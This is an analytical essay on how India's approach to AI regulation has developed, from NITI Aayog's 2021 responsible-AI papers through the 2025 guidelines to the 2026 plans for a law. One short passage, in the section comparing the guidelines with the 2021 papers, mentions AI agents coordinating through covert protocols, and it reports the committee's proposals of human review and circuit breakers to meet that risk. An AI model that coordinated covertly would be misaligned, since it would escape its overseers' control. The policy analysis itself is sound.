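In its late-2020 draft on enforcement, NITI Aayog started from voluntary self-regulation for private companies, to be tightened as the risks became clear. In the final version of August 2021, Satish and Syal made the rules depend on risk from the start:

- **Low risk:** companies regulate themselves, perhaps with some supporting structure for complaints and accountability.
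- **Unclear risk:** government tests the system in a sandbox, a controlled trial in which officials can watch its effects before wider use.
- **High risk:** where a system could violate fundamental rights or is highly likely to cause harm, government considers closer scrutiny and mandates responsible AI practices.
- **Public procurement:** government mandates those practices for any AI it buys.

Existing sector regulators would stay in charge, which Satish and Syal expected would avoid conflicting rules and reduce the cost of compliance. The stock market regulator, SEBI, already required brokers and mutual funds to report the AI they used, and the national digital health programme already had a sandbox. This approach is sensible for finance and health, which have strong regulators, but policing has no equivalent of SEBI. On predictive policing, Satish and Syal noted only that the law on electronic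 evidence did not cover such algorithms and might need amending.

The table compares the draft with the final paper.

| Measure | Draft, late 2020 | Final paper, August 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The general starting point for companies | For low-risk uses | Narrowed |
| Mandatory practices for high-risk uses | Yes, through guidelines and standards | Yes, though mostly in the form "may mandate" | Kept |
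| Mandatory practices in public procurement | Possible | Recommended | Strengthened |
| Ethics committees for procurement | Accountable for the principles throughout a system's life | Optional expert committees, depending on the project | Softened |
| Third-party audits | A possible requirement for high-risk uses | An option for companies | Softened |
| Whistleblower protection | Every ethics committee should ensure it | Absent | Lost |
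| Council for Ethics and Technology | Advisory | Advisory, with a wider membership | Kept |

The ethics committees are the biggest loss. CIS had complained that the first draft left unclear where such committees would fit into government. In response, the NITI Aayog draft on enforcement attached them to individual AI systems and gave them model terms of reference. A committee would weigh harms against benefits, recommend whether to approve the system, decide whether it needed an external audit, and document every review. Its members would include a lawyer, a social scientist and someone from the community the system served, and none could have a conflict of interest.

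Satish and Syal replaced this with a mechanism that "may be formulated" for some projects. They dropped the community representative and the rule on conflicts of interest. They worried about adding regulation to a slow procurement system and did not want a body that only issued clearances. That worry is reasonable, because a committee for every chatbot would waste a lot of time. But they could have limited the full committees to high-risk purchases, as they did with other duties. They gave no reason for leaving out whistleblowers.

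### The Council for Ethics and Technology

In the enforcement draft, NITI Aayog introduced the Council by claiming that the 2018 strategy "proposes an Oversight Body", which Deccan Herald quoted. This claim is wrong, or at best very generous, because the strategy proposed ethics councils only for its research centres and no body to advise regulators across the economy. Satish and Syal described the 2018 councils correctly in the final paper and did not repeat the claim.

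The software industry had doubts about the proposed oversight body. NASSCOM (2020) asked its members whether it was necessary at this stage and how effective it could be. The draft had already ruled out enforcement powers because NITI Aayog thought existing regulators were better placed to enforce rules. In the final version, the Council would cover all digital technology, update the principles, help regulators and ministries draft rules and laws, and keep their policies consistent. Satish and Syal listed ten kinds of members. They added experts on the environment, national security and cybersecurity to the draft's list of lawyers, computer scientists, industry representatives and civil society groups.

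The Council's most important job was to identify high-risk uses together with the sector regulators. In the draft, NITI Aayog had asked the public to suggest a method for this. Satish and Syal described the European Union's risk categories and an Australian table that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, but left the choice of method to the Council.

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a Delhi think tank, made this its main objection. ORF's *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll*, published around the start of 2022, praised the approach as ambitious but called it incomplete without a scale of risk. The criticism is right, because a developer could learn from the August paper that high-risk systems face mandatory practices, but not whether its own system was high-risk. ORF also wanted a way to apply the principles to systems already in use, such as the facial recognition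 that schools in Delhi and Tamil Nadu used to take attendance. Its complaint about missing membership criteria is only partly fair given the list of ten, although Satish and Syal did not say who would appoint the members or pay for the Council.

There is no sign that the government ever set up the Council. In its commentary, ORF still treated the Council as a proposal and urged MeitY to fill the gaps. Without the Council, the August scheme had nobody to draw up the list of high-risk uses that its strictest rules depended on.

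### Facial recognition at the airport

NITI Aayog's *Adopting the Framework* (2022), the third paper in the series, tests the principles on Digi Yatra, a civil aviation ministry programme that lets air passengers verify their identity by face instead of repeatedly showing documents. Passengers who sign up create a digital identity, which cameras verify at airport checkpoints. Others still show their documents to a guard.

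NITI Aayog had helped to build the project it was reviewing, so it was not a neutral examiner. In 2021 the foundation that runs Digi Yatra asked it to find a startup to develop the system. NITI Aayog appointed an expert committee to define the risks and guide the work, then ran a competition with the foundation, Amazon Web Services and the government's Atal Innovation Mission. But its involvement also brought the principles in at the design stage, as the 2021 papers had recommended.

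The facial recognition paper calls for use of the technology to be voluntary and rejects efficiency as a sufficient reason for using it. If Digi Yatra became compulsory, it would have to pass the Supreme Court's tests for restrictions on privacy. Under the 2018 version of those tests, a measure must have a legitimate goal, be a suitable way to reach it, be the least restrictive of the equally effective options, and not affect people disproportionately. A compulsory Digi Yatra would probably have difficulty meeting the third condition, because guards can already check documents by hand and the government would have to show that this is less effective.

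The recommendations went well beyond airports. According to Outlook Business' *Govt needs to bring codified data protection regime at earliest*, NITI Aayog wanted a data protection law that bound state agencies, including the police, and protected facial images as sensitive data. It also wanted rules on who is liable for harm from facial recognition, Kumar reported in *NITI Aayog calls for policy and legal reforms*. Those rules could be industry codes and self-regulation, or a statute, so NITI Aayog again left open whether they would be binding. It also suggested again that organisations deploying AI could set up an ethics committee.

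Many of the responses were favourable. SFLC.in welcomed the initiative. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, broadly supported it but wanted more safeguards, according to its own summary, DSCI (2025). The sharpest criticism came from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, which said NITI Aayog had failed to address the threat from police use of facial recognition, MediaNama reported.

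The drafters wrote that governments around the world had used facial recognition to suppress protest, and they wanted the police under the data protection law. But they tested their framework on Digi Yatra, a much easier case. Digi Yatra compares a willing airport passenger with that passenger's own record, while a police system may compare a stranger with a whole gallery of faces. If the software hypothetically matched two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, a check against one record would almost never produce a false match, but a search through a million faces would produce about ten. Consent is the main safeguard in the airport case, but the people in a police gallery may never have agreed to be there.

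Consent soon came into dispute even at airports. The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* describes a "troubled rollout". It reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation filed information requests about the programme in August 2023, and that the ministry replied that Digi Yatra was not mandatory.

NITI Aayog then distanced itself from the study. It had published the 2022 version as its own discussion paper, with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a Delhi research group, as "Knowledge Partner". *Adopting the Framework* (2023), a NITI Aayog white paper, presented the work as a study that Vidhi had conducted with NITI Aayog's funding. *Adopting the Framework* (2024) appeared as a "research paper" with a disclaimer in which NITI Aayog declined to vouch for the data or the method. The trade publication Biometric Update still attributed the argument to NITI Aayog in its July 2024 headline, *Digi Yatra needs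 more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues*.

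## NITI Aayog and the regulation of AI since 2022

After its work on facial recognition, NITI Aayog turned to AI as a source of economic growth, and MeitY took over regulatory policy. The government's position on regulation changed more than once. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering an AI law. In October 2026 the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the risks now warranted one.

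### The advisory of March 2024

The government's position was unclear even in 2023. Around the time of the statement to Parliament, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that included regulation of "high-risk AI systems". Mohanty and Sahu (2024) write in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* that the government swung between leaving AI alone and intervening directly. Their paper for the think tank Carnegie India draws on seventeen anonymous interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars.

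Government policy shifted most sharply in March 2024. In an advisory that took effect immediately, MeitY told companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India, and to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people). NITI Aayog had never proposed anything so strict for private companies. After heavy criticism, the government replaced the advisory with one that didn't require permission. The second advisory was still in force that November.

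Mohanty and Sahu attribute the confusion to disagreement inside the government. MeitY preferred a "light touch". A member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention", and an official who helped frame AI policy complained that MeitY was not doing enough about the risks. Another official said that the March advisory resulted from a different agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. That may be true, but the claim is anonymous and convenient for MeitY, which had taken the blame.

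Their survey of opinion in government also covers the principal scientific adviser, the central bank, the telecom regulator, the prime minister's office and the national security secretariat. It does not mention NITI Aayog, although Mohanty joined MeitY's drafting committee the following year as a NITI Aayog fellow.

### The guidelines of November 2025

The next attempt was slower and more open. An advisory group under the principal scientific adviser set up a subcommittee whose members included Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras who had contributed to the 2021 papers. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July, MeitY appointed an eleven-person committee, led by Ravindran and including Ghosh and Mohanty, to review the submissions and write the final text.

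In the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the committee set out seven principles, which it called sutras:

1. **Trust is the Foundation:** without trust, people will not adopt AI widely.
2. **People First:** humans should keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
3. **Innovation over Restraint:** other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
4. **Fairness and Equity:** developers should test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
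5. **Accountability:** responsibility depends on each party's function, the risk of harm and the care it was required to take.
6. **Understandable by Design:** users and regulators should get clear explanations, as far as is technically feasible.
7. **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability:** systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of faults and use resources sparingly.

The third principle, labelled "pro-innovation", is worded as a tie-breaker. It favours letting a product go ahead when a regulator is undecided, but it does not require regulators to ignore good evidence of harm.

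The committee decided against a separate AI law "at this stage" because it thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code already cover impersonation by deepfake, and the data protection law covers training on personal data without consent. The committee also found gaps. It wanted a review of the law that bans telling parents the sex of a foetus, which is meant to prevent sex-selective abortion, because an AI model that reads medical scans could reveal the sex. It also wanted Parliament to amend the Information Technology Act, which protects platforms from liability for what others post if they do not modify it. This protection does not seem to fit a system that writes the content itself.

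For most other risks, the committee relied on voluntary codes, standards and audits, with incentives such as government endorsement for companies that adopt them. Regulators could make some of these measures compulsory as the industry matured. The committee also advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary, whereas MeitY had tried to require approval in March 2024.

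The India AI Governance Guidelines proposed an AI Governance Group of senior officials to coordinate policy and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. They also proposed a larger role for the recently created AI Safety Institute, which would test systems and draft standards. Sector regulators would keep their enforcement powers. MeitY would be the lead ministry, and NITI Aayog would be one of several advisory bodies.

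### How the guidelines compare with the 2021 papers

Both documents have seven principles, but the committee took its seven from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), whose own committee on AI in finance had reported in August 2025. Fairness, accountability and transparency appear in most lists of AI principles, so their presence in both documents is weak evidence that one list came from the other. Ravindran and Ghosh could have brought ideas from NITI Aayog, but the text does not establish that they did. In the preface, the principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, credited the vision of "AI for All" to the prime minister rather than to NITI Aayog.

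| Subject | Responsible AI papers, 2021 | Guidelines, 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the principles | Constitutional rights | The RBI committee's report | No |
| Discrimination | Two principles, on equality and on inclusion | One principle, on fairness and equity | Yes |
| Privacy | A principle of its own | Covered by the data protection law and technical tools | Partly |
| Enforcement | Existing sector regulators | Existing sector regulators | Yes |
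| Controlled trials | Sandboxes where the risk is unclear | Sandboxes with some legal immunity and published results | Mostly |
| High-risk uses | Government may mandate responsible practices | Extra safeguards may apply, with voluntary measures first | Partly |
| Public procurement | Mandatory responsible practices | Training for officials who buy AI | No |
| Central body | Independent advisory council with civil society members | Group of officials, with expert advisers | Partly |
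| Advanced AI | General AI excluded | Autonomous agents and loss of control included | No |

The change on procurement matters most because NITI Aayog had taken its firmest position on AI bought by the government. The 2025 committee recommended training officials to manage these purchases but did not say what they should require of sellers.

The guidelines are the stronger document on advanced AI. Ravindran's committee considered AI agents that might coordinate through covert protocols, and it recommended human review at critical points. It suggested automatic circuit breakers where software acts too fast for a person to intervene, as in high-speed trading.

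The committee also had no method for deciding which uses are high-risk, a gap ORF had criticised, and recommended developing such a method.

The committee drew most clearly on NITI Aayog's work when it cited a 2020 paper on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). Under DEPA, a person's data moves from one organisation to another only with a digital consent token, so the software enforces the consent rule. The committee used DEPA as an example of what it called a "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build legal requirements into a system's design. It considered extending DEPA to training AI models but warned that privacy tools can reduce a model's performance and that DEPA can do little about a model's effects after training.

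### NITI Aayog's growth reports

In his foreword to NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), Subrahmanyam, then CEO, wrote that the path to 8% growth was "decisive AI adoption and innovation". ETV Bharat reported that India was on course for 5.7%. Research and development, helped by generative AI, was to supply at least 20–30% of the extra growth, and technology services perhaps another 15–20%.

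Subrahmanyam singled out banking and manufacturing as industries that could use AI immediately. NITI Aayog had left both out of its priority sectors in 2018. It had thus shifted its attention from sectors that the market neglected to sectors where the market was working and could move faster.

When the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, launched the report in September 2025, she said she wanted regulation to keep pace with AI adoption because AI could harm society, according to ThePrint's *At launch of NITI Aayog report, Sitharaman calls for regulation*. But she did not want regulation that "literally wipes out technology itself", ETV Bharat reported. Her opinions did not commit NITI Aayog to anything.

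The Frontier Tech Hub, which produced the roadmap, deals with risk only as an adviser. NITI Aayog's official page, *NITI Frontier Tech Hub*, describes it as a "trusted partner" that helps departments and states use new technology and mitigate its dangers. The hub also works closely with business. Outlook Business' *NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub Rolls Out Roadmap for Leadership* reports that it developed a manufacturing roadmap with the industry association CII and the consultancy Deloitte, under the guidance of a council of industry leaders.

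Another NITI Aayog roadmap is closer to the spirit of #AIForAll because it focuses on India's 490 million informal workers. IAS Gyan's *NITI AAYOG REPORT ON AI FOR INCLUSIVE SOCIETAL DEVELOPMENT*, a summary for civil service candidates, presents the roadmap as advancing skills, access to data and the principles of responsible AI, a subject to which whole papers had earlier been devoted.

### What the leaders have said

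Kant has been the most outspoken of the former chief executives, though more on industrial strategy than on regulation. In July 2026, four years after leaving NITI Aayog, he argued that India did not need to build the biggest AI models. "The race is never won by the first mover," he said in a conversation reported in Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*. He wanted India to apply AI to healthcare, education, manufacturing and cities, and to lead in only a few parts of the supply chain. He also expected AI to create new kinds of work, as earlier technologies had.

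This personal view is close to the "late-movers' advantage" of the 2018 strategy, but it leaves most questions about regulation open, because a country that uses foreign models could still have strict rules for the hospitals that deploy them.

Between those dates Kant served as India's G20 sherpa, the prime minister's representative in negotiations among the large economies. Mohanty and Sahu cite a ministerial declaration from India's G20 presidency as a sign of the country's "pro-innovation" approach. But ministers from many countries agreed on the text, so it is poor evidence of what Kant thought.

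In his official foreword of September 2025, Subrahmanyam stressed urgency. He also spoke of a "sector-specific approach", according to ETV Bharat. He meant that some industries should adopt AI now while others develop new products, not that AI should be regulated by sector.

Neither Iyer nor Jain is known for a position on AI regulation. The facial recognition paper came out while Iyer was CEO, but its call for a data protection law was NITI Aayog's position at the time and not necessarily his own.

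Mohanty has been much more explicit. On 19 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, he called India's framework "light-touch, agile, flexible" and said the government would intervene on specific risks such as deepfakes. ANI's *India positions balanced AI regulation as model for global south* (2026) identified him in its headline as a NITI Aayog fellow. He is a non-resident fellow there and a fellow at Carnegie India, but does not speak for either. He was also defending a policy he had helped write as a member of Ravindran's committee.

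### The case for light regulation and the case against

Ravindran's committee argued that India's main goal for now was to use AI for growth and inclusion, and that heavy rules would burden a young industry. It added that voluntary measures could change as quickly as the risks did and would produce evidence of what worked, which regulators could use when they wrote binding rules.

None of the industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed wanted a separate AI law, and one warned that "urgency will create problematic regulation". Microsoft, however, had advocated new laws for the most capable models, while one technology executive thought that AI posed no new risks and needed no new rules. Most of the civil society representatives also opposed a comprehensive law for now, and one scholar feared that a single law for every use of AI would lack the necessary nuance.

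The critics objected mainly to self-regulation. One scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that helps established companies. Another believed that voluntary commitments encouraged experiments that could hurt people. Academics wanted regulators to step in where AI could cause irreversible harm or violate fundamental rights. An activist wanted regulation to start with the government's own use of AI, including facial recognition in public services.

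The two sides agreed on more than the slogans suggest, but they disagreed about whether existing laws are adequate and whether voluntary measures will reveal any gaps in them.

The critics have a good case on existing laws. The committee listed statutes that could apply to discriminatory hiring software, which protect disabled and transgender people, members of Scheduled Castes and Tribes, and, through the Code on Wages, women. The list was illustrative, but it includes no law against a private employer whose software rejects applicants because of their religion. The constitutional ban on religious discrimination in employment applies to government jobs.

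The argument from evidence also has a weakness. The committee wanted a national database to which companies could report AI incidents without fear of penalties. This would encourage honest companies to report, but a lender that never checks its software for bias will have nothing to report, and rejected borrowers may not know that software made the decision. An almost empty database could mean either that AI is safe or that nobody is checking for harm. Independent audits of a few sensitive uses would help show which is true. The committee did suggest third-party audits, but only to support voluntary compliance.

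### The turn towards a law in 2026

On 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. It then began setting up the bodies that Ravindran's committee had proposed, with some changes. In April 2026 the Ministry of Electronics & Information Technology's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) created a ten-member group. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a briefing from an association of privacy professionals, called the group India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across ministries.

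The committee had suggested the principal scientific adviser as chair and seats for regulators such as the RBI. MeitY made its own minister the chair and left the regulators out. It added economic officials, including the chief economic adviser, and asked the group to study AI's effects on jobs. NITI Aayog's CEO is a member, so Chhibber held the seat first and Jain took over in August. MeitY later also appointed the expert committee, according to Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*.

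The group also has to sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on the availability of data, skills, legal frameworks and the capacity to help workers adjust. These criteria measure readiness rather than safety, so the categories don't provide the missing risk scale. For example, a bank might have excellent data and trained staff for a credit-scoring system that still treats some borrowers unfairly.

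The change of course came on 3 July, when S. Krishnan, the top official at MeitY, said "We may need to make a new law", but gave no date for one. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that he said new rules under existing laws had been enough for the first problems, but the time for AI regulation was "getting right".

Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, welcomed the shift in August and called for a comprehensive law. (Sumit Jain works at the Centre for Competition Law and Economics and is not NITI Aayog's CEO.) They argued that American restrictions on advanced models and United Nations findings on weak safety standards had destroyed the government's trust in self-regulation. They wanted regulators to approve AI-led automation in healthcare and finance before companies deployed it.

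Their main concern was workers, since India has a huge young population and a weak safety net. They proposed retraining and some form of income support, possibly a universal basic income. Workers need this help, but an AI law is an odd place for it. A worker who loses a job to software needs the same help as one who loses it to a factory closure, and a general unemployment scheme would cover both without requiring proof that AI was the cause.

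Vaishnaw announced on 8 October that MeitY would publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. He said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to do most of the regulating, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he put safety first and called deepfakes a particular danger. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he has in mind a short law that leaves most of the detail to companies and technical standards, which could keep regulation light.

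One of his October proposals dealt with procurement, an old concern of NITI Aayog's. Business Standard reported that the government would draw up a list of approved companies and that only they could bid for AI projects from central and state departments. NITI Aayog had wanted to control how the systems must work, whereas an approved list controls only who may sell them. A list is easier to administer, but a reliable company can still sell a department a biased system.

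MeitY made the announcements, and press reports on them do not mention a role for NITI Aayog. Others will write the law, and NITI Aayog's formal channel for advising on it is its CEO's seat on the ministers' group.

The 30-day period ended on 7 November without a consultation paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to these developments, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. New capabilities are a fair reason to revise a draft, but the models will keep changing, so the same reason could justify a delay of any length.
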